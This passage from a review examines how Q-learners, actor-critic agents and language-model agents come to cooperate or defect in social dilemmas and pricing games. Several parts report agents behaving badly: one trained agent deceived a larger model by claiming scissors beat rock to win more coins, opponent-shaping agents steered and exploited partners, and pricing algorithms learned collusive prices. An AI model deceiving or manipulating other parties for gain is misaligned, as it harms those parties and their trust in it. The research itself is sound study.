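Suppose the agent takes action a in situation x, receives payoff u and finds itself in situation x′. It then changes one estimate:

new Q(x, a) = Q(x, a) + α[u + δ max Q(x′) − Q(x, a)]

Here max Q(x′) is the agent's highest estimate in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor δ sets how much future rewards count. Both lie between 0 and 1. All other estimates stay the same.

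The expression in square brackets is the prediction error. Like the Bush-Mosteller stimulus, it is the payoff minus a reference level, here Q(x, a) − δ max Q(x′). For an agent that always faces the same situation and takes its preferred action, the reference level is (1 − δ)Q, the estimate converted into a payoff per round. For example, it is 3 when δ = 0.9 and the estimate is 30.

A Bush-Mosteller player compares every payoff with one aspiration level, whereas a Q-learner's reference level is its value estimate for the action it took in that situation, which it updates after each prediction error. If cooperation keeps yielding 3, the prediction error shrinks to zero, as a Bush-Mosteller player's stimulus does under habituation. But the Q-learner keeps cooperating, because its choice depends only on which action has the higher estimate.

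Most studies use ε-greedy exploration. The agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions, it therefore takes the one with the lower estimate in a fraction ε/2 of rounds.

Mutual defection can lead to cooperation. In one example, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where δ = 0 and α = 0.5. Both value defecting at 3 and cooperating at 1.6, and neither explores.

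1. Both defect and get 1. The prediction error is −2, so the value of defecting falls to 2.
2. Defecting still ranks higher, so both defect again. The error is −1, and the value of defecting falls to 1.5.
3. Cooperating now ranks higher. Both cooperate and get 3, which raises the value of cooperating from 1.6 to 2.3.

The agents left mutual defection because they valued cooperating at more than 1. If they had valued it at 0.8, the value of defecting would have fallen towards 1 but remained higher. They also switched in the same round. An agent that switched alone would have received 0, which would have lowered its value for cooperating to 0.8.

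### Spontaneous coupling in agents without memory

Banchio and Mantegazza explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* why agents might keep switching together. Their agents have no memory of past rounds, so each stores only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In each round, both players have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a higher g makes cooperation more attractive. With g = 1.5, the payoffs are those in the example above, halved and then raised by 1.5. This change doesn't affect Q-learners if their starting estimates are rescaled to match.

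Banchio and Mantegazza simulated 100 pairs for each of 11 values of g over 100,000 rounds, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9. The pairs learned to defect only when g was low. At higher values they moved between cooperation and defection in irregular cycles and spent most of their time cooperating. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a cycle runs as follows:

1. Both agents prefer to cooperate and get 3. Now and then one of them explores, defects and gets 4, which raises its value for defecting.
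2. After enough such surprises, one agent comes to prefer defecting. Its partner now gets 0 for cooperating, so the partner's value for cooperating drops quickly and it starts to defect too.
3. Both get 1, and the value of defecting falls fast because both agents update it in almost every round. They rarely cooperate, so their values for cooperating hardly change and still largely reflect the earlier period of mutual cooperation.
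4. Defecting falls below cooperating for both agents at about the same time, and they return to cooperation.

Neither agent learns how badly cooperation does against a defector, because both return to cooperation at about the same time. The agents explore independently, but their estimates move together because each payoff depends on both agents' actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling. Neither agent can threaten retaliation, because without memory it cannot respond to what its partner did. Banchio and Mantegazza note that a similar pattern appears in earlier work on learners with aspiration levels.

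The coupling requires exploration to be rare. For agents with identical starting estimates and very small steps, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a cooperative resting point exists only if ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 (g = 1.5), this limit is about 0.42. At ε = 0.1, their formulas imply that such a pair would prefer cooperation about 97% of the time. Mutual defection is a resting point at every exploration rate, so the starting estimates also matter. With g = 1.8, all simulated pairs that started in the region where the theory predicts cooperation did cooperate, but only some of those that started elsewhere did. When the agents start with different estimates, the equations can behave chaotically, but the simulations still show similar cycles.

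This kind of cooperation arises because an agent learns about its two actions at different speeds. At ε = 0.1, it updates its estimate for the preferred action in 95% of rounds and for the other in 5%. (Hysteretic Q-learning instead uses different speeds for outcomes that are better and worse than expected.) If the agent could work out what the other action would have earned and updated both estimates after every round, it would learn to defect. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so the gap between the estimates would approach 1. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that learners in a broad class learn a dominant strategy if they update their estimates for all actions equally fast.

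### Agents that remember the last round

An agent that remembers both moves of the last round distinguishes four situations and stores eight estimates, one for each action in each situation. Either action can have the higher estimate in each situation, so there are 16 possible strategies. According to Barfuss and Meylahn, only three of these can be equilibria when both agents use the same strategy and rarely explore: always defect, grim trigger (here, cooperating only after mutual cooperation) and win-stay, lose-shift.

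Tit-for-tat is not on the list because it is not the best reply to itself. A patient learner does best by always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player, even after that player defects, but tit-for-tat would retaliate.

Win-stay, lose-shift, unlike always defect, is an equilibrium only if the agents are patient. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the following round of mutual defection. With a discount factor of δ, defecting therefore leaves the player worse off if 2δ is more than 1. In general, without exploration, δ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P), the gain from defecting once divided by the loss from one round of mutual defection. Exploration raises this threshold because it makes the response to a defection less reliable. In the same game, Barfuss and Meylahn's threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 at ε = 0.1.

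Grim trigger remains an equilibrium at lower discount factors than win-stay, lose-shift, but it does not preserve cooperation among agents that keep exploring. Exploration has the same effect as trembling-hand mistakes. At ε = 0.1, a chance defection by either agent ends mutual cooperation with probability 0.0975 per round. Restoring it requires both agents to cooperate by chance in the same round, which has probability 0.0025. Two grim-trigger agents therefore both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds, compared with about 82% for two win-stay, lose-shift agents.

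### Fluctuations that favour cooperation

Two agents may not learn win-stay, lose-shift even though it is an equilibrium. Barfuss and Meylahn studied whether they do using Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next situation by its highest action estimate, while Expected SARSA averages the estimates, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action.

Researchers first removed chance from the learning process. When each agent immediately adopted the best reply to its partner's strategy, at most 1.6% of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the agents instead gradually adjusted their estimates in the direction of the average update, up to 40–50% of starting points did. This required learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. At higher rates, most starting points led to constant defection.

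Barfuss and Meylahn then let the agents learn from random samples of play, as real algorithms do. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose to more than 80%, about twice the share when learning involved no chance. The shares playing the other two strategies first grew and then shrank, which suggests that random fluctuations move agents away from those strategies more easily. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis and tested only a few example settings.

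As with stochastic collusion, chance moves pairs to a cooperative outcome that they would not reach by following their average motion. Bush-Mosteller pairs must learn fast to escape mutual defection quickly, but the Q-learning agents did best with small learning rates. Agents that updated after every round took about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and those that collected many rounds before updating still took about 100,000.

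### The share of time spent cooperating

Many simulations reduce exploration over time, so each pair of agents eventually settles on fixed strategies. An algorithm in a changing market may have to keep exploring, in which case it never settles. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) ask what share of the time two Q-learners spend on cooperative strategies when the exploration rate ε and the learning rate α stay constant. They prove that, if α is small enough, a pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the long-run shares of time do not depend on the starting point.

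To predict these shares, they compare how easily fluctuations can dislodge each equilibrium. An agent changes strategy when the order of its two estimates in some situation reverses. This is most likely in the situation where the estimates are closest, so the equilibrium with the larger minimum gap should last longer. Setting the gaps for always defect and win-stay, lose-shift equal gives a boundary. Win-stay, lose-shift should dominate if δ exceeds

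2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

With payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and almost no exploration, an agent that cooperates against a constant defector loses 1, so the gap for always defect is 1. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects after mutual cooperation gains 1 now and loses 2δ in the next round, so the gap is 2δ − 1. This is less than 1 for every δ below 1, so defection should always dominate by this boundary, even though win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ is above 0.5. If T is 6 and R is 5 instead, the second gap becomes 4δ − 1, and cooperation should dominate when δ is above 0.5. At ε = 0.1, this threshold rises to about 0.63.

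Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. For each combination, they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds from different starting estimates. They evaluated the boundary's predictions with the macro F1 score, which accounts for false alarms and missed cases and weights both outcomes equally. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

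These scores depend on what counts as cooperation. One of the strategies that Meylahn and Schäfer label cooperative cooperates only after mutual defection, so without exploration, two agents using it would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When Meylahn and Schäfer classified the runs by actual moves, the boundary predicted well whether mutual defection would fill more than half of all rounds (scoring about 0.95), but was less reliable at predicting whether mutual cooperation would fill at least half (0.6 to 0.7). Near the boundary, one agent cooperated while the other defected much of the time, and each was exploited about equally often.

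The predictions also became less accurate as the discount factor δ rose. Meylahn and Schäfer left out values of δ above 0.85 because even 200 million rounds might be too few for the shares to settle.

### Exploration when defection damages the environment

In Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, more exploration always makes cooperation harder to sustain. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, found a case in which a moderate amount helps. In a stochastic game, the players' actions can change the situation they face next. Their game starts in a prosperous state, where the players play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and gives the partner 5. Any defection moves both players to a degraded state where they get nothing. They have a 5% chance of leaving it in each round,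 so they stay there for 20 rounds on average.

The agents are actor-critic learners, which store action values like a Q-learner but use them to adjust action probabilities gradually. The learning rule makes them explore by pulling these probabilities towards an even mix with strength η. With δ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection. With η = 1.5, all of them led to cooperation. At higher values, the pull also weakened the preference for cooperating.

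The pull helps because a strong preference for defection fades unless defecting keeps earning more. As the agents become more willing to cooperate, they preserve the prosperous state more often, which makes cooperation more valuable. Here the environment punishes defection. In the ordinary repeated game, only the other agent's strategy does, and exploration makes that punishment less reliable. Geng and colleagues' equations describe average motion, so the effect does not depend on lucky fluctuations.

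### The dispute over pricing algorithms

Much of the research on Q-learners comes from economists who worry that pricing algorithms will learn to keep prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated Q-learning sellers that repeatedly competed on price. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Their strategies included a limited period of punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices. The result held when sellers' costs or demand differed, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

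Abada and Lambin questioned this interpretation in 2023. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, they argue that a decline in exploration is a key cause of these cooperative patterns, and that the apparent rewards and punishments may be artefacts of the learning process. An agent that stops exploring no longer tests whether undercutting its rival would be profitable.

Such patterns can arise through spontaneous coupling, without any intended punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that prices set by their memoryless agents would look like those of a cartel, with long periods of high prices and short, intense price wars. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell whether the sellers were retaliating. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment supports them, and would exclude those that result from a failure to optimise. Banchio and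 Mantegazza reply that algorithms can systematically fail to optimise. They would count as collusion any mechanism that gives sellers an incentive to keep prices above the competitive level, even if no firm intended it.

In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, cooperative strategies can dominate even when exploration never fades, so fading exploration is not necessary for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But they did not test whether the pricing strategies that Calvano and colleagues found would survive constant exploration. They caution that their result does not yet amount to algorithmic collusion, because firms would need a reason to choose such algorithms.

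Whether algorithms learn to collude may also depend on what they observe. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) analyses actor-critic algorithms that choose how much to produce. If they observe only the last period's price, they can learn the competitive outcome under a condition on the payoffs. With certain richer information about past play, they never learn it, although they may learn a collusive one. Possnig also cites a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose by 28% after a critical mass of firms had adopted pricing algorithms. This suggests that the concern about collusion extends beyond simulations, but higher margins alone do not show how the algorithms kept prices up.

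### An experiment in which Q-learners always defect

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) reports that independent Q-learners learned to defect in every situation, which seems to contradict the cooperative findings. These agents, used as a comparison for a new algorithm, remembered the last round and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 300,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

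Their settings differ considerably from those of the other studies. In the table, the temptation ratio is (T − R)/(R − P), the minimum discount factor that win-stay, lose-shift requires when agents do not explore.

| Study | Payoffs T, R, P, S | Temptation ratio | Exploration rate ε | Discount factor δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banchio and Mantegazza (no memory, g = 1.8) | 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Cycles with mostly cooperation |
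| Barfuss and Meylahn | 1.5, 1, 0, −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Mostly win-stay, lose-shift |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | 1 and 0 for T and S, others varied | Varied | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.55 to 0.85 | Cooperation or defection, depending on the payoffs |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Always defect |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting once gains 2, and the following round of mutual defection loses 2. Because the loss comes later, defecting gives a higher discounted return at any discount factor below 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium. Grim trigger can be one if agents rarely explore. At ε = 0.5, an agent takes the action it does not prefer in a quarter of all rounds. Its partner's response then depends so weakly on the agent's choice that grim trigger is no longer a best reply to itself, and always defect is the only equilibrium left. Meylahn and Schäfer's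 boundary is consistent with this, since cooperation would dominate only at an impossible discount factor of 24.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used a different learning rate, which fell each time an agent updated an estimate and was below 1% after 1,000 updates. The fluctuations that helped Barfuss and Meylahn's agents would therefore have faded, but even lasting fluctuations could not have made win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium with these payoffs.

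The experiment shows that Q-learners can fail to cooperate even when they remember the last round and give substantial weight to the future. It does not contradict the positive results from the other studies, where cooperation occurred under favourable conditions. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes another example, in which two agents with ε = 0.01 and a temptation ratio of 0.2 cooperated most when they learned slowly and valued the future highly.

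Bharadwaj and colleagues obtained cooperation by changing what the agents learned from. When each agent received the average of both payoffs, cooperating became the better action whatever the partner did, and the agents always cooperated. Their own algorithm, Kant-Q, updates an estimate only after rounds in which all agents took the same action. It therefore compares the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection and never learns that exploiting a partner yields 5. Each agent using Kant-Q needs a signal of whether the actions matched, and it can't detect or punish a partner that always defects.

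The exploration rate had a large effect in a shared-fishery task in the same paper. Five agents trained on their average catch took 2 tons each over 12 months if they had explored at a rate of 0.5 during training, and 113 tons each if the rate had been 0.1. The best common policy yielded 120 tons. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, less exploration alone would probably not have produced lasting cooperation among the independent learners. It could have made grim trigger an equilibrium, but agents that continue to explore rarely cooperate under that strategy. A fairer test of whether such agents can learn to cooperate would both reduce exploration and lower the temptation payoff from 5 to 4, so that patient agents could sustain win-stay, lose-shift.

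## Neural-network and language-model agents trained in social dilemmas

The learners described so far each stored only a few numbers. A neural network has thousands to billions of adjustable weights, which let it learn from images or text, and a language model starts with habits learned from human writing. When researchers trained each language model on its own payoff in social dilemmas, the models still learned to defect, including those that cooperated at first.

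### From grid worlds to language models

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-learning agents in small grid worlds. Each agent's neural network estimated the values of its actions from an image of its surroundings. In a game called Gathering, the agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other agent. They fired more often when apples were scarce. Cooperation and defection here were patterns of behaviour that the agents had to learn over many steps, rather than single moves.

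Other researchers added mechanisms to produce cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) review several of them in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Foolproof Cooperative Learning (2020) uses separate value estimates to learn both cooperative and retaliatory strategies. Learning to Incentivize Others (2020) lets agents share rewards with one another. Most of this work used small networks that began untrained. Piche and colleagues asked whether language models, which have already learned human norms, would also fail to cooperate.

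Training makes lasting changes to a language model's behaviour by changing its weights. During a conversation the weights stay fixed, but the model's next move can still depend on the earlier rounds in its prompt. Piche and colleagues studied changes to the weights.

### What GRPO training did to cooperation

They trained open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself:

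- The repeated prisoner's dilemma had payoffs T, R, P and S of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game, to make it harder for the model to rely on what it had read about it.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see both sets of values. Each states how many items it wants to keep. If the claims exceed the supply, the players receive items in proportion to their claims.
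- In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages before they make their claims.

In Trust-and-Split, if both players claim everything, each gets five coins. These are worth 50 to the player with the higher hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the lower hand claims nothing, the other gets 100. Each player holds the higher hand about half the time, so both then average about 50. Cooperation therefore requires a player to accept nothing in one round and trust its partner to do the same later.

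The training method was a version of GRPO that credits each move with later payoffs as well as the immediate one. It compares the discounted total of these payoffs with the average from other games that share the same random events.

Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them began with average payoffs above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and their payoffs then fell towards 1. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before their payoffs collapsed, whereas the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

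A short calculation suggests why later payoffs did not sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents usually cooperate and one defects once, the defector gains 2 immediately. If its partner retaliates in the next round with probability r, the defector then loses 3r on average, or 2.7r after discounting at the rate of 0.9 used in training. Defecting therefore increases its total payoff unless the partner retaliates at least 74% of the time, so a cooperative but forgiving model gives its partner a reason to defect. Earlier language models were more forgiving and less retaliatory than people in this game, according to research by Fontana and colleagues cited in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This may explain the decline in cooperation, although Piche and colleagues trained different models.

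Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs learned to cooperate but could be exploited. In Trust-and-Split, two such agents averaged 49.9 each, almost the maximum. When one of them played an agent trained with GRPO on its own payoff, the cooperator averaged 17.5 and its greedy partner 50.6.

### Opponent shaping

An agent can also keep its own reward and take into account how its behaviour affects the other agent's learning, an approach called opponent shaping. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness").

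Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' adjustable numbers, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. An ordinary policy-gradient agent changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The second argument is the other agent's parameters after a learning step of size η. That step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can influence it.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a policy-gradient partner's incentive to cooperate more is proportional to 3r − 1, where r is here the first agent's reciprocity, its tendency to return cooperation and defection in kind. An ordinary learner ignores its own influence on this incentive. A LOLA learner accounts for the fact that a higher r makes the partner learn to cooperate faster, which benefits the LOLA learner, so part of its update favours raising r. If neither agent can respond to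 past moves, the partner's incentive is always −1 and the LOLA learner cannot influence it.

Agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a less compute-intensive method that Duque and colleagues published in 2025. It assumes that an agent's partner tends to choose actions with higher long-run value, so the agent can shape its partner's behaviour by influencing those values.

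An agent's advantage, A, is the amount by which its total payoff from a given round onwards exceeds the average. Ordinary policy-gradient training weights the agent's move in round t by its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the first agent has done in recent rounds.

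Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, and a cooperative move has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the added term is 0.77 and the total is +0.27. Training then makes cooperation more likely in that situation, even though the agent's own advantage from the move is negative. If both earlier advantages were −1, the total is −1.27, and training discourages cooperation more strongly than the −0.5 alone would. The agent thus learns to help its partner after doing well in earlier rounds and to withhold help after doing badly, much like a tit-for-tat player.

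During training the method needs both agents' payoffs. After training, each agent chooses its moves without seeing the other's private information.

### What Advantage Alignment achieved

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment eight times per game, using a different random seed each time. The table shows average payoffs per round in the two splitting games. Where the players earned different amounts, the first number is for the player named first.

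| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| A cooperator and a greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and lost little to greedy agents, but they exploited unconditional cooperators in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, they cooperated both with each other and with a player that always cooperates. In a comparison based on three seeds, they averaged 2.96 out of a possible 3, compared with exactly 1 when β was set to zero, which removes the added term.

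One of the eight runs was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, and two ended at the greedy payoff in each of the splitting games. In these failed runs, the probabilities that the software used to generate text diverged from those it used for training, and the models stopped following the required format. The software may therefore have contributed to the failures as much as the incentives did. The successes come from a single model family. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down, with a sharp rise in randomness after about 400 training steps.

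The method also relied on varied partners. In half of the training games, the agent played against an earlier version of itself. Without these older partners, agents in Split No-Comm fell back to the greedy payoff. In the population simulations described earlier, slow learners could sustain cooperation because they still reciprocated after others had stopped. Older versions of an agent could play a similar role, but only if they reciprocated. Training against older versions without the Advantage Alignment term led to greedy play in all three games.

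Piche and colleagues also used GRPO to train new agents against partners with fixed weights. In Trust-and-Split, an agent facing the much larger GPT-OSS-120B began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so it deserved more coins, and the larger model, running with little reasoning, accepted this. An agent facing an Advantage Alignment partner learned to cooperate. Both agents learned by the same method, so the difference came from how their partners responded.

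Opponent shaping does not always lead to cooperation. Piche and colleagues note that Segura and colleagues showed with ShapeLLM in 2025 that language-model agents can steer opponents into outcomes that the shaping agent exploits. How an agent learns to use its influence depends on its reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that agents trained in Avalon, a hidden-role game rather than a social dilemma, learned in controlled tasks to change other players' votes when the reward explicitly measured that effect.

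### Longer histories and lower cooperation

A language model can change its play in a repeated game without any change to its weights, because its prompt contains earlier rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of this record affects cooperation. Copies of the same model played one another for up to 500 rounds, and the prompt showed them between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds. It also told them to aim for long-term reward and gave a 99% probability of another round. The models reasoned in writing before each move.

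The table shows how often four of the seven models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, as averages of three runs.

| Rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% | 81.7% | 2.7% | 42.3% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 93.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 12.3% | 91.3% | 100% | 100% |
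| 80 | 20.6% | 85.3% | 100% | 100% |

The three models not shown also cooperated in at least 99.9% of decisions whenever they could see one or more past rounds. But this cooperation did not carry over to the other games. In a three-player public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 4% when it could see 80. Across all four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

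The content of the record mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the oldest 78 of 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially. A long record shows a model old defections that it would not see if it were shown only two rounds. As histories grew, the written reasoning contained fewer expressions of cooperation but about as many of betrayal and risk.

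Removing the written reasoning often restored cooperation. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of decisions with reasoning and in all of them without it. In the public goods game, however, Gemma-3-12B earned only the payoff for no cooperation without reasoning, and more with it.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They selected the examples by reasoning style, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught cooperation directly as well as forward-looking reasoning.

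### Which stage of training matters

Many of the same researchers then looked for the origin of this sensitivity to history. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three released versions of each of seven model families: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. None of this training specifically used social dilemmas. Copies of each version played repeated games with either 2 or 40 rounds visible.

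Across six games, the longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the growth in this effect came before any training on preferences or rewards, so the result does not support attributing the whole effect to reinforcement.

The base models are also an imperfect baseline. In a three-player donation game with 40 visible rounds, they cooperated in 53% to 54% of decisions regardless of the payoffs. The imitation-trained versions cooperated 13% to 16% of the time, and the final versions 9% to 12%. Because the base models' rate was close to one half and did not change with the payoffs, they may have been choosing almost at random. If so, they had no cooperative strategy in this game for later training to remove. In other games, the base models chose one action far more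 often than the other, so random choice cannot explain all of their behaviour.

### Contributions that do not follow the stakes

Models that cooperate reliably with copies of themselves may just be repeating a fixed pattern of behavior. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five commercial or openly available production models. In the game it used, six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 50%, and an average of 20 units each when p is above 50%.

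Four of the five models contributed roughly 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although this only cost them money. Huynh and colleagues then reworded the prompt in neutral terms and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player, out of 40.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, own payoff stressed | 10% risk, own payoff stressed | 90% risk, own payoff stressed |
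|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. When asked separately, three of the models could usually identify which strategy had the higher expected payoff, but their contributions hardly changed. A very cautious player might contribute 20 units even at a 10% risk, but caution cannot explain contributions when there is no risk.

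The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed each model beside five scripted players who always contributed 0, 2 or 4. For four of the models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and risk explained very little. But the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, including some who copied the group. In all 186, the best strategy was to contribute the fair share, which the models tended to do anyway.

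This experiment provides little evidence about learning from rewards and penalties, because the game pays out only once, after the last round, and the agents never see the outcome of the lottery. A Bush-Mosteller player would have received no payoff to learn from during the game. The results are more useful for showing that steady cooperation is not evidence of learning.

### Rules that sustain cooperation

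Tewolde and colleagues changed the game rather than training the models further. They tested GPT-4o and five more recent model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. In games played once, the five newer configurations almost always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

They then added one of four mechanisms to each game:

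- Under repetition, the same players meet again and see what happened in recent rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners but see a new partner's record. One version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, a player can let a mediator choose its move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
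- Under contracts, players agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves.

Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay 2 to the player it exploited. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. The models had to propose such contracts and vote on them.

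The table averages results over four social dilemmas. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulated selection process in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
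| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The selection process used replicator dynamics, which also describe agents that learn slowly by Cross's rule. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed the little there was. Repeating the game made selection favour cooperation, because a model's payoff then depended on how its partners responded to it.

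Mediation and contracts worked better than repetition in the initial mix of models, but unlike repetition, they require someone to carry out the mediator's plan or enforce the payments. Repetition succeeded here with records of only three rounds, so this result does not conflict with the losses that Liu and colleagues found with much longer records.

### Comparison with the Bush-Mosteller rule

None of these experiments was designed to test the Bush-Mosteller rule. The comparison below is an inference from their published results, not a statistical fit to the agents' choices.

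Fast Bush-Mosteller learners can satisfice, staying with mutual cooperation although defecting would earn more. By contrast, the models that Piche and colleagues trained with GRPO began with some cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but abandoned it. Their baseline was the average return from other games in the same group, so mutual cooperation counted as bad whenever unpunished defection had earned more in another game.

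Advantage Alignment agents kept cooperating, and in the prisoner's dilemma they did not exploit unconditional cooperators. Satisficing cannot explain their cooperation in Trust-and-Split, though their behavior resembles it. In each cooperative round of that game, one player gets 100 and the other gets 0. A player that judges each round separately would treat 0 as a reward only if its aspiration level were negative, and then it would treat every outcome as a reward. A learner could value this arrangement only by judging several rounds together.

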